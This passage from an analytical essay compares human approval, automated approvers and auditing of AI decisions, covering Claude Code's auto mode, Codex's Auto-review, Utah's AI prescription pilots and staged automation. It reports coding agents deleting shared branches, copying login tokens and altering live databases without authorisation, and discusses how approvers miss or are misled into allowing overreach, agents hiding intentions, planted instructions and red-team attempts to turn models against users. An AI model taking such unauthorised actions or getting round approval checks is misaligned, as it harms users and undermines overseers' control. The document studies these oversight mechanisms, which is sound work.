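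The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American advocacy group, rejects the idea more completely. Writing for EPIC in *Does Meta Care About User Safety?*, Schroeder and Tobin-Miyaji (2025) argue that AI reproduces patterns in its training data, so a system trained on Meta's past reviews would approve the kinds of product Meta has approved before, including ones that hurt people. They add that a main purpose of risk assessment is to find new risks, which they think AI cannot do, and that blaming a machine lets executives avoid responsibility for their own policies.

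The claim that AI cannot find new risks is too strong. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) reports that when OpenAI's automated code reviewer comments on new code within the company, the code's author changes it in 52.7% of cases. Spotting a bug is easier than foreseeing how teenagers will use a chatbot, but it still requires finding a problem that nobody has pointed out. The objection also may not apply to Meta if, as Sherman says, the company mainly applies rules that people wrote.

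EPIC's point about past approvals is harder to answer, and it also applies to audits. Auditors who compare automated decisions with what Meta's reviewers would have decided can show that the system is consistent with the company's standards. If those standards were too lax, the auditors will report a low error rate and the harm will continue. EPIC therefore wants regulators to require companies to publish risk assessments that independent experts can scrutinise. Publication would also let outsiders check Meta's claim that it automates only low-risk decisions.

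### An automated approver in Claude Code

Auditing after the fact can't prevent the first irreversible mistake. Software companies have tried to keep a check before each action by having an automated approver do it. People then examine how well the approver performs instead of deciding each case.

Anthropic built Claude Code's auto mode partly in response to its own accidents. The company's coding agents had deleted shared branches of a code project after misreading an instruction, copied an engineer's login token to an internal computing cluster and tried to alter the structure of a live database. Each time, the agent was pursuing the user's goal but took a step the user had not authorised.

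Auto mode sorts the agent's actions into three tiers: harmless operations, edits inside the user's project, and everything else. Only actions in the third tier go to the automated approver. These include running operating system commands, sending requests to websites, using outside tools, changing files elsewhere on the computer, and launching further agents. The first tier also covers actions that the user has specifically allowed in advance, but auto mode suspends very broad permissions, such as one for every Python program, because they would let the most dangerous commands bypass the approver.

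The second tier is a small-scale form of audit, since edits take effect immediately and the user can undo them later. It relies on the user reading the version history at some point.

In the third tier, one model makes both passes described earlier on the same material. Most actions clear the fast filter, so the slower, more expensive reasoning is rarely needed.

The approver sees only the user's messages and the agent's actions. When Anthropic tested also showing it the agent's messages and tool outputs, the approver became worse at spotting actions that went beyond the user's request. When it saw only the agent's actions, it missed the fewest harmful ones but blocked things that users had clearly asked for.

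The default policy contains more than twenty rules for blocking, which organisations can change. They cover actions that destroy or leak data, weaken security, trust unknown code or bypass another person's review. The approver must also work out what the user has authorised, and is instructed to treat anything the agent chose on its own as unauthorised. Under these instructions, a request to "clean up my branches" does not permit the agent to delete a batch of them.

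When the approver blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way to do the job. A person has to step in only after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. If the agent is running where nobody can answer, the program ends instead. This reserves human attention for sessions in which the agent is blocked repeatedly, but a single harmful action that the approver wrongly allows will not trigger human review.

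### How often auto mode is wrong

Anthropic reported in March 2026 that the two passes together had a false-alarm rate of 0.4% and a miss rate of 17%. The false-alarm rate comes from 10,000 real actions by agents working for Anthropic's own employees, and amounts to about 40 false alarms. The miss rate comes from a much smaller sample of 52 real actions that had gone beyond what the user wanted, of which the approver missed about nine.

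The first number is fairly precise. Allowing for chance, the true rate for work of this kind is probably between 0.3% and 0.5%. The miss rate is much less certain because it is based on only 52 cases, nine of them misses. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 8% to about 30%, so the retailer could be letting through anywhere from 8 to 30 wrong decisions a day. Anthropic would need roughly 220 cases to estimate the rate to within five percentage points.

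A second weakness is how the set was built, which adding more cases would not fix. Anthropic took the 52 cases from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later, so the set excludes harmful actions that nobody noticed. If those are also harder for a model to recognise, the true miss rate is higher than 17%, and the confidence interval does not account for this.

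In April, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, independently tested auto mode on deliberately ambiguous tasks. It missed 81.0% of the actions it should have blocked (95% interval 73.8% to 87.4%). They attribute this result to a very different workload and do not think it contradicts Anthropic's 17%.

In the post that gave the 17%, Anthropic also examined why the approver had failed, as an auditor should. In most of the misses it examined, the approver had identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented. For example, a user had asked the agent to tidy up a proposed code change, and the approver treated this as permission to overwrite the project's shared history. Reading a handful of cases closely revealed a common cause that thousands of quick approvals might never have shown. Anthropic tried rewording the approver's instructions but found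 no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. The retailer's auditors might likewise discover why the system makes a mistake and still be unable to prevent it.

The second pass is responsible for most of the misses, since the fast filter alone missed only 6.6%. A company might accept this loss because false alarms use up attention too. In their 2025 post, Trębacz and colleagues give a formula for the value of a warning from OpenAI's code reviewer:

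P(correct) × cost saved − cost of human checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

P(correct) is the probability that a warning is right. At the rates given earlier, the fast filter alone would stop about 935 of the retailer's decisions a day, of which 93 would be wrong, so P(correct) is about 10%. The two passes together would stop 123, of which 83 would be wrong, which raises P(correct) to 67%. If staff spent five minutes on each blocked decision, they would need 78 hours a day to check those stopped by the filter alone, and about 10 hours with both passes. Using the filter alone would catch ten more errors, but each would take nearly seven more hours of checking. That is too long for most refunds, but it is very little time to spend on preventing a command that might delete a hospital's records.

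Anthropic judges the 17% by what the user was doing before. It considers auto mode a large improvement for someone who had switched off the prompts altogether, but arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully reads every command.

By August Anthropic had strengthened the approver and re-examined sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged. Of the sessions in which users approved actions by hand, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This audit is more informative than a set of invented tests because it examined real work. However, users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different jobs, and a model rather than a person graded the harm. The figures also cover only flagged sessions, so they don't measure how common such harm is overall.

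Some customers still require human approval for actions that are hard to undo. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a set of customer stories published by Anthropic, describes an engineer at the software company Gusto who checks each step by hand when working on live infrastructure. A manager at Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, has configured auto mode so that it cannot approve emails or chat messages to other people. These customers were presumably chosen because they like the product, which makes their exceptions more significant.

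Users also have to make these choices themselves, because most people now start in auto mode. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), by 12 November 2026 it was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan, but sessions that run without a user present and those set up for American health-privacy rules still started with manual approval.

### OpenAI's Auto-review

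OpenAI released a similar system, Auto-review, for its coding agent Codex in April 2026. Codex normally works inside a sandbox, which limits the files it can change and whether it can use the internet. It must request approval to do anything outside the sandbox. With Auto-review, a second agent answers these requests in the user's place. OpenAI's documentation, *Auto-review*, calls this "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", because the sandbox's limits don't change.

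Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no approval. The other 720 would each have interrupted the user. Auto-review allowed 713 of them and refused seven. Codex found a safer way to continue in four of the seven cases and stopped to ask the user in the other three, so auto-review reduced the interruptions from 720 to three.

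| | Claude Code's auto mode | Codex's Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| Actions it checks | Most actions other than reading files and editing the project | Requests to act outside the sandbox |
| What the approver reads | The user's messages and the agent's actions | The same, plus the agent's visible messages and the outputs of its tools |
| When it interrupts the agent | After 3 blocks in a row or 20 in a session | After 3 refusals in a row or 10 in the last 50 reviews |
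| How often it allows ordinary actions | 99.6% of 10,000 real actions | 99.1% of real requests to leave the sandbox |
| Catch rate for overeager actions | 83% of 52 real cases | 90.3% of artificial cases |

The catch rates do not show that OpenAI's approver is better. Anthropic used actions that agents had really attempted, while OpenAI used artificial examples because dangerous actions were too rare in its internal traffic. Artificial cases may be more or less obvious than real ones. The rates for ordinary actions are not equivalent either, since OpenAI's covers only requests to leave the sandbox, where risky actions are probably more common. OpenAI also calculated its rate from requests that users had approved. If users approved them by reflex, some of the refusals counted as Auto-review's errors may have been correct.

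The companies disagree about whether the approver should read the outputs of the agent's tools. OpenAI provides them and also lets the approver look up missing information, though the approver rarely does. Anthropic withholds them to keep out planted instructions. The retailer would also have to decide whether its automated approver should read the customer's emails, which might contain an explanation or an attempt to trick the approver.

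Trębacz and colleagues at OpenAI report that testers sometimes misled Auto-review into allowing actions it should have refused, and they do not expect such systems ever to offer firm guarantees. Auto-review also does not check actions inside the sandbox. An agent hiding its intentions could do damage there, or make a request that only looked harmless.

### Checking the automated approver

It seems odd to trust a second AI model to check an AI agent that nobody can trust unchecked, and the two may share the same weaknesses. Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge that OpenAI's code writer and code reviewer are the same underlying model. They watch for signs that the model has learned to get around its own checks, but say they have no clean way to measure this directly. Instead, they compare how often the reviewer's comments lead to a change, which is 46% for code written entirely by the AI and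 53% for code written by people. They consider these rates similar. In a separate test, cutting the reviewer's reasoning time hurt its performance more on AI-written code than on human-written code. That may be an early sign of a shared weakness, or AI-written bugs may be harder to find.

Defenders reply that an automated approver is much easier to test than a person. It has one narrow job, and a company can run it on a thousand known cases overnight, change its instructions and run it again. It also does not tire, so its performance on the last case of the day should match its performance on the first. Outside firms can test it too. Anthropic had a safety company, Apollo Research, test auto mode and strengthened the approver in response. Apollo then tested it again with cases that Anthropic had not seen. Across all of Apollo's cases, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Another firm, Trajectory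 Labs, made 720 attempts to turn Anthropic's models against their users in auto mode, and none succeeded. Anthropic arranged both tests, and they could measure only the kinds of failure that the testers had thought of.

This answer has some force, but only if people keep examining the approver after it goes into use. Trębacz and colleagues call over-reliance "a serious risk", since teams may come to treat a clean automated review as a guarantee. It also becomes harder to say who is responsible. The Gusto engineer told Vorwerck that "you're still responsible for what happens", but he checks his riskiest work by hand. A user who leaves everything to auto mode would answer for actions she never saw. She would be worse off than the approver in Elish's moral crumple zone, who had at least a minute to look.

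Auditors also have to sample the actions that the approver allowed, to find any it should have blocked. They may be drawn to review only the blocked actions, because there are few of them and users complain about them, but reviewing those finds only false alarms.

At the retailer, an automated approver with an 83% catch rate would allow 9,877 decisions a day, 17 of them wrong. Auditors who examined 200 of these each day would expect to find a wrong one about every three days, or about seven in 20 days. If the catch rate had fallen to 60%, they would expect to find about 16 in 20 days, enough to alert them to the drop. At half an hour per claim, the audit would take 100 hours a day, still a large share of the 167 hours that approving everything takes. But to measure the catch rate, the auditors only need to establish whether each decision was right. If they could do that in five minutes, the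 sample would take about 17 hours a day, or two people's work, and they could keep the half-hour investigations for the few errors they found.

That calculation applies if 1% of the retailer's decisions are wrong. Coding agents seem to attempt dangerous actions far less often, so auditing their approvers takes more work. If only one of the 713 requests that Auto-review allowed in OpenAI's example had been harmful, an auditor choosing requests at random would have had to read about 357 for an even chance of finding it.

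## The case for widening automation in stages

The retailer cannot sensibly choose between approval and audit until it knows how often its system is wrong, and it can only learn that by examining decisions. Supporters of staged automation think it should do this while approval still protects its customers. At first, staff would have to approve each refund before it was paid. Once the system had a good enough record, it would pay refunds immediately and staff would review all of them afterwards. Later, they would review only a sample. Before each step, someone would compare the system's record with a condition the retailer had written down in advance, called a *stage gate*. The system would keep its existing scope until it met that condition.

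The middle stage saves no labour, because checking 10,000 refunds a day at a minute each takes 167 hours whether staff do it before or after payment. Staff can also no longer stop a bad payment. But customers get their money sooner, and the retailer learns how much it can recover after paying a false claim, which it could not learn while staff were blocking most of them. Once staff check only a 5% sample, the work falls to about eight hours a day.

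### Four things that can widen

An organisation can widen automation in several ways, and a record that supports one of them may be weak evidence for another.

- **Types of case:** the retailer could let the system decide claims about damaged goods as well as missing parcels.
- **Size of stake:** it could raise the limit for automatic payment from $300 to $1,000.
- **Reversibility:** it could stop holding payments for a day, after which a mistake costs more to undo.
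- **Time without review:** auditors could look at a month's decisions together instead of a day's.

The last of these, less frequent review, is easy to overlook because the system keeps making the same decisions. Yet a fault that produces 25 wrong refunds a day would affect 25 claims before a daily review and about 750 before a monthly one. It also helps to change one thing at a time. If the retailer raised its limit and moved to monthly reviews in the same week, it would struggle to tell which change was responsible for a later rise in losses.

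### Doctronic's three phases

Utah's prescription pilots are the most fully documented attempt to widen a medical AI system's scope in stages. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which the legislature created in 2024, can agree with the relevant regulator to suspend particular state rules for one company for up to 12 months at a time. The office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the terms for Doctronic. Despite the word "Draft" in the title, the parties signed it in October 2025.

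The agreement allows only a narrow range of cases. Doctronic's system may renew an existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days if the drug is on a list of about 190. It may not start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. The patient proves her identity and photographs the pill bottle or its label, and the system checks a database for more recent prescriptions. The patient then answers questions about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illness and laboratory tests. The system must escalate complex or contradictory cases to a physician, and the patient or pharmacist can also request a physician.

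In the first phase, a physician reviews every decision for the first 250 patients before the prescription goes to the pharmacy. In the second, which covers the next 1,000 patients, the prescription goes straight to the pharmacy and a physician reviews every decision afterwards. In the third, physicians review 5–10% of renewals each month. They also analyse the escalated cases every quarter and the whole system every year.

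With a monthly review, a patient could finish a 30-day prescription before anyone checked the decision. At a 5% sampling rate, nobody would ever check 19 out of 20 decisions.

The signed terms are vaguest about what the system must achieve to advance. Doctronic has to report how often its AI approves requests, how often physicians agree with it and how often prescriptions reach the pharmacy. In later phases it must also report how often patients and pharmacists ask for a physician, how long each renewal takes and a customer satisfaction score. Several of these measures have little to do with safety, and the agreement doesn't set a required value for any of them. It also doesn't set a minimum length for any phase.

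Sources differ on what the number 250 counts. The agreement counts patients. Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026) reported in January that physicians would review the first 250 prescriptions in each group, and Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, relaying a Politico report, also described 250 in each class of medication. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes the original terms as 250 prescriptions in total and the count by group as a later change. Each group of drugs now becomes eligible to advance separately, but the office must still approve each advance.

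If all prescriptions counted toward a single total, a few hundred renewals of common blood-pressure pills could end the approval requirement for every drug on the list, including blood thinners that the system had hardly ever handled. Counting by group prevents this. If there are nine groups, physicians will check at least 2,250 prescriptions before the last group advances, and the rarely used groups will stay under approval longest.

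Grouping drugs can still hide differences between them. The agreement's list put flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats, in the same cardiovascular class as amlodipine, a common drug for high blood pressure. If the groups follow these classes, a clean record on amlodipine would have counted towards renewing flecainide without prior review. The state has since removed flecainide from the list, along with butalbital, a sedative used in headache pills. Removing individual drugs lets the state exclude the riskiest cases while automated renewals continue for the others.

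### The first results

Utah published five months of results in May 2026. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%. Physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, for the remaining 9%. They considered 69% of the escalations appropriate and 31% overcautious.

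Out of every 100 requests, the AI recommended about 66 renewals that the physician accepted and six or seven that the physician would not yet sign. It also escalated about nine patients it could have handled itself. The office welcomed this caution and said it was in no hurry to reduce it. If Doctronic did reduce it, the share of requests that the AI decides could rise from 72% to about 81% without the pilot moving to a new phase. Loosening an escalation threshold widens a system's scope, as raising a spending limit does, so a gate needs to cover it too.

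Agreement with the AI rose from 91% to 97% after a second physician's review, according to ICT&Health's *AI autonomously prescribes drugs. Is it safe?*. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, adds that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with one another. This suggests that some of the initial 9% disagreement reflected ordinary differences between doctors. But the state had said it would re-review cases where the physician and the AI disagreed. If only those cases got a second review, agreement could only rise, because nobody was checking for bad renewals that the first physician had accepted.

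Doctronic's proposal to the state had cited earlier evidence that looked better, a study of 500 urgent-care consultations in which the AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's 99.2% of the time. That figure is not directly comparable with the later one, because choosing a treatment for a new complaint is a different task from judging whether an old prescription is still suitable. This difference is a good argument for starting with human approval. If Utah had relied on the 99.2% figure and begun by reviewing only a sample, pharmacies would have received the renewals that physicians were unwilling to sign without more information.

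About three months into the pilot, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a public status page, notes that Doctronic rated the risk from its disagreements with physicians as "minor-to-moderate" at most. Outside testers who tried to mislead the system found potential weaknesses, but the office thought the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely.

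The office did not yet have good evidence that the pilot benefited anyone, because it had left most measurements of benefit for later phases. This is partly unavoidable, since the system cannot save physicians much time while a physician checks every renewal. Whoever decides whether to end approval must therefore decide before seeing the main benefit.

### The medical board's protest

In a letter of 20 April signed by 11 of its 14 members, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. The signers wrote that they had learned of the agreement only after the system went live. Like the American College of Physicians, they objected that renewals are not routine, and they warned that patients could stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

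The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) said that physicians and public health experts had reviewed the plan before launch and that a physician was still approving every renewal. Officials argued that the pilot therefore already met the standard of care. They also noted that the board's role is advisory and invited it to examine the data with them.

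The reply addresses the danger to patients in April but not the board's underlying worry about what would happen when physicians stopped approving each case. Officials answered that worry only by promising that Doctronic would have to demonstrate "consistent safety" in phase one before moving on. They did not say how much disagreement they would tolerate. A numerical threshold would have given the board something definite to accept or dispute.

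The board has since gained some influence. It now has an AI working group that meets regularly with the office and comments on new proposals. The office says it will also send future proposals to third-party evaluators.

Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group, raised a related objection in May, warning that human review in pilots like these becomes "episodic rather than continuous". That accurately describes phase three, and supporters of staging would call it the purpose of the scheme. The two sides disagree about whether occasional review is enough once a system has a good record.

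Mello (2026), in *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals*, objected that the state had no plans for an independent evaluation or for publishing Doctronic's findings. The state has since published results and started an independent evaluation, which answers part of the criticism. According to TechTarget, Mello also warned that a vendor may change its product significantly after the first approval without facing the same scrutiny again. A staged scheme is especially vulnerable to this problem because the results that justify each step come from a particular version of the system.

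Doctronic was slow to leave phase one. Physicians were still checking every decision in July, according to The Insider's *В штате США Юта ИИ будет выписывать рецепты без надзора человека*, a Russian-language summary of an Associated Press report, although the company hoped to switch to full automation soon. Its initial term ran until October 2026, and the office has said that continuing beyond it requires a decision.

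### Later pilots with numerical gates

Utah set firmer conditions for the companies that followed. One of them, Legion Health, has a system that renews psychiatric maintenance drugs, such as common antidepressants. According to a summary from the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, physicians review the first 250 requests before the prescription goes out and the next 1,000 afterwards. Legion moves to monthly random samples only if physicians agree with the system on more than 98% of the first group and more than 99% of the second.

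Nolla Health's pilot widens the types of cases AI may decide, because its system issues first prescriptions as well as refills. According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), adults with acne can use Nolla's app to get creams and other topical treatments without visiting a doctor. The system uses photographs and the patient's answers to choose from a fixed set of treatments. The pilot started in September 2026 and will run until 5 October 2027.

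| | Doctronic | Legion Health | Nolla Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the AI may do | Renew about 190 common drugs | Renew psychiatric maintenance drugs | Prescribe and refill topical acne treatments |
| Approval before issue | First 250 patients; now 250 prescriptions in each drug group | First 250 requests | First 100 patients |
| Gate to the next stage | Physician agreement, with no figure in the signed agreement | Over 98% agreement | At least 95% agreement and no missed hard stops |
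| Review of every case afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Next 1,000 requests, with over 99% agreement | 500 patients |
| Sampling | 5–10% each month | Random sample each month | At least 10% each month |

The Nolla column combines two accounts that do not match exactly. ASCO AI in Oncology describes one physician approving each prescription in the first stage, daily reviews in the second and a weekly sample in the third. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's general rules for such pilots require two independent physicians in the first stage, weekly reviews in the second and monthly samples in the third. The office also expects the company to meet its gate "across hundreds of cases", which would be hard with 100 patients unless many received several prescriptions.

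Nolla's gate requires at least 95% agreement and no missed *hard stops*. A hard stop is a rule that forces the system to block a request or hand it to a person, for instance because the patient is pregnant, is under 18 or has severe acne. The agreement rate alone is not enough because it counts every disagreement equally. Prescribing a drug to a pregnant patient who should not have it would count the same as a difference of opinion about which cream to try first, and a 95% threshold would allow five disagreements in 100 cases. Requiring no missed hard stops keeps dangerous errors like that prescription out of the five, provided that the reviewers notice them.

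The required agreement rate may be easy to meet. Nolla says that clinicians already agreed with more than 96% of its recommendations before the pilot, which would put it above its threshold from the start. Doctronic's agreement rate in May was 91%, which would have fallen short of the later thresholds for both Nolla and Legion. After a second review the rate was 97%, which would have met Nolla's threshold but not Legion's. The state would therefore have to specify whose agreement counts and how much is enough.

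Nolla's scheme also automatically and immediately suspends autonomous prescribing after any severe adverse event, critical system failure or data breach, and returns the pilot to full physician review. The company must report any such event within 24 hours. Doctronic's agreement allows the office to modify or end the pilot at any time, but the system keeps its scope until the office decides to act.

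### Airliners and driverless cars

Regulators have granted permission in stages for decades in fields where they cannot test every possibility in advance. For many years, American rules kept twin-engine airliners within an hour's flight of an airport, in case one engine failed. Under a scheme called ETOPS, the Federal Aviation Administration extended the limit to two hours in 1985 and to three in 1988, for aircraft and airlines with sufficiently reliable engines.

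The measure is how often an engine shuts down in flight. Current American rules set a threshold for each airline of 0.05 shutdowns per 1,000 engine hours (one in 20,000 hours) for routes up to two hours from an airport, generally 0.03 for routes up to three hours, and 0.02 (one in 50,000 hours) beyond that. An airline that exceeds its threshold must look for a common cause and report to the regulator.

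The required reliability rises with the stakes, as it does between Legion's first two stages. But failures are easier to identify in aviation than in prescribing. Pilots notice when an engine stops, and everyone can agree on whether it did, while a physician has to judge whether a renewal was wrong, and other physicians may disagree.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles issues separate permits for testing driverless cars with a safety driver, testing them without one, and deploying them to the public. A separate commission decides whether a company may carry paying passengers. In October 2023, one of Cruise's cars hit a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path, then dragged her as it tried to pull over. The department suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and deployment but let the company continue testing with a safety driver. Because the state had licensed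 each stage separately, it could return Cruise to an earlier one without banning its cars altogether.

### Widening without gates

In most software, scope grows without such a scheme. For example, 49.5% of Claude Code's active command-line users have written standing permissions. A user typically adds one when she is tired of answering the same question. She sets no error rate for the agent to meet, and the rule stays in force until she deletes it, even if the underlying model changes. A rule that covers every Python program widens the types of case, the stake and the time without review all at once.

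Anthropic's February 2026 study of how people use its agents found a similar shift with experience. New users let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for highly experienced users. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching the agent and stepping in.

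This is an informal kind of staged automation, in which each user decides from her own sessions when to relax her oversight. Her judgment may be sound, since she knows her project and has seen the agent's work, but it takes into account only the mistakes she noticed. People who had a bad experience may also have stopped using the agent, which would leave the experienced group disproportionately made up of people whose trust caused them no trouble. A user looking back over a clean record would not see either problem.

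Companies sometimes narrow automation after widening it, as Anthropic did with the broadest of these permissions in auto mode. According to reports in July 2026, OpenAI withdrew a long-running model's internal access and later restored it with less scope than before. The restoration was in effect another stage of automation.

### What a complete scheme specifies

An organisation that wants outsiders to be able to check its scheme would settle six things before the first stage begins. For the retailer's move from approving every claim to sampling small ones, they might be as follows.

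| Element | The retailer's version |
|---|---|
| Scope | Missing-parcel claims up to $300, for the current model, instructions and escalation rules |
| Measure | Share of decisions that a reviewer with the full file finds wrong, and no payments above the limit without approval |
| Sample | Every claim at first, then 200 a day at random |
| Duration | At least eight weeks, including a major sale |
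| Who decides | The head of audit, who has no target for paying refunds quickly |
| What sends it back | Any automatic payment above $300, or seven or more wrong decisions in a day's 200 |

Utah's agreements define scope well but duration poorly, because they measure it by counting cases. That is reasonable for a prescription service with few patients, which may take months to reach 250. If the retailer copied the rule, its system would reach 250 claims in 36 minutes and finish both review stages within three hours. By then, nobody would have seen how it handled a weekend, a postal strike or a new kind of fraud. Requiring a minimum number of weeks would prevent this, although it may still be unclear whether meeting any of these thresholds shows that a system is reliable.

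Whoever decides whether to widen automation should not benefit from widening it. Doctronic calculates its own agreement rate and sends it to the state each month, but the state office decides whether to advance to the next stage. The office says it verifies the key figures and is having an outside party validate the data. State approval may not be enough, however. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that Utah can waive only its own rules, which leaves open whether Nolla's system also needs clearance from the federal Food and Drug Administration as a medical device.

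A rule for going back is useful only if enough people are available to carry it out. Suppose the retailer reached the sampling stage and dismissed most of its 21 approvers, as Meta dismissed many of its risk reviewers. If the auditors then found seven wrong refunds in a day, 10,000 claims a day would go back to a handful of staff. The retailer would have to leave customers waiting, approve claims without reading them or ignore its own rule. It could avoid that choice by keeping some trained reviewers in reserve, or by agreeing beforehand which claims would wait. Either would reduce the savings that made sampling attractive.

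## Do human approvers catch errors?

The calculations so far assume that the retailer's approvers stop 70 of each day's 100 wrong refunds. People approving a coding agent's actions did far worse when Anthropic tested them.

The company hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text on the screen changed, so nothing dangerous could run.

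The testers refused the dangerous command in 143 of the 1,053 sessions, or 13.6%. Allowing for chance, the true rate for similar people is probably between 12% and 16%. Anthropic's automated approver blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers' catch rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Some of that decline may reflect who was still answering requests by then, since testers who click quickly reach 50 sooner. The automated approver's catch rate did not change with the length of the session.

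If the retailer's staff did no better, they would stop about 14 wrong refunds a day. Each error stopped would take about 12 hours of reading, compared with less than two and a half hours at a 70% catch rate. An audit that found and fixed only the courier-file fault, which causes 25 errors a day, would prevent more errors than all 21 approvers would stop.

### What a person adds to an automated approver

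An organisation could use both a human and an automated approver, and Anthropic published enough detail to work out how much the human would add. The automated approver blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, and testers blocked six that the automated approver allowed.

| | Automated approver blocked it | Automated approver allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
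| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The automated approver, a person, or both stopped 943 commands (89.6%). Adding a person therefore raises the catch rate by about half a percentage point over the automated approver alone.

The testers caught six of the 116 dangerous commands that the automated approver allowed. Based on their catch rate, they would have caught about 16 if their mistakes had been unrelated to the approver's. The shortfall is probably too large to be chance. Perhaps some dangerous commands look harmless to both people and models. An organisation that adds a second check can't assume that it will catch its usual share of the errors that the first one missed.

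However, nobody in the experiment worked alongside the automated approver. A person who saw only the requests that a model flagged as doubtful would have fewer to read and a reason to be suspicious of each, but a person who knew that a model had already allowed a command might barely look at it.

The experiment was also limited because the testers were working in code that was not theirs, so they had nothing of their own at risk and little idea which files mattered. An engineer whose own database was at risk would probably look harder. But the task should have been easier than real work in some ways, since the testers knew they were being evaluated and the commands were clearly dangerous. The obvious danger helped the automated approver too, since it did far worse on the deliberately ambiguous tasks set by Ji and colleagues.

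Anthropic also sells the product that performed better, and it published the result to explain why it was making auto mode the default. It gives no false-alarm rate for the testers, so we can't tell whether they were approving everything or refusing requests almost at random. The study covers only the approval of computer commands, which is different from approving a refund or a prescription.

### A higher catch rate with plainer requests

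*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports a very different result for people who did not work in software. They supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. The assistant attempted 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. The 34 people who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of this overreach and allowed 94.1% of the actions the task required.

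Participants took about eight seconds per request, yet their catch rate was more than four times that of Anthropic's testers. There are several possible reasons. Each request described the action in plain language, including the amount of money or the recipient. More than a third of the actions were overreach, while the testers saw one such request in a whole coding session. The day was also too short for much fatigue, and participants had just answered questions about what they would let an assistant do, which may have put them on guard.

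The 59.6% depends partly on what counts as a mistake. Thirty of the 34 let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which Yan counted as overreach but many people would consider helpful. Excluding that action, they blocked 68%. Even so, 12 of the 34 let the assistant permanently delete an old work timesheet that nobody had asked it to touch.

### Approval in everyday use

Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission requests, most of which are harmless. Testers in the experiment also approved 86% of clearly dangerous commands. If users behave like the testers, they are only about 11 percentage points less likely to approve a clearly dangerous command than an ordinary one.

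Many developers say they don't read every request. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115 others. Of the 107 who answered questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeated the purpose of using a faster tool. These answers are self-reported, so developers are probably less careful than the figures suggest.

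Most of them say they pay closer attention when the risk is higher. About 77% report checking more carefully when the agent wants to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 64% when a request is unexpected. This is sensible if the risk is visible in the request, but it doesn't help with a dangerous command that looks routine.

The nearest thing to evidence about harm in real use is Anthropic's comparison of flagged sessions. Serious unrequested harm appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Harm counted as serious if it scored at least 7 out of 10, a level comparable to deleting rows from a live database. The rate was also higher with manual approval at every other level of severity.

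The comparison covers only flagged sessions, so the gap could come from differences in what the safety systems flag. Suppose serious harm is equally common in both modes, occurring in 24 of every 100,000 sessions. If the safety systems flag 1,000 of every 100,000 auto mode sessions, including those 24, the rate of serious harm among flagged sessions is 2.4%. If they flag only 381 of every 100,000 manual sessions, again including all 24, the rate is 6.3%. The safety systems might well flag more harmless sessions in auto mode, because the agent works for longer without stopping. The bias could equally run the other way. Finding out would require the rate of harm across all sessions.

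The manual sessions also don't isolate the effect of human attention. Many users have standing rules that let commands run without asking for approval, so some of the harm may have come from commands that no person saw.

### Clinicians who receive wrong advice

Researchers first described automation bias in aviation and later found it in medicine. In a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, the least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Wrong suggestions misled the most experienced radiologists less, but their accuracy still fell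 from 82.3% to 45.5%.

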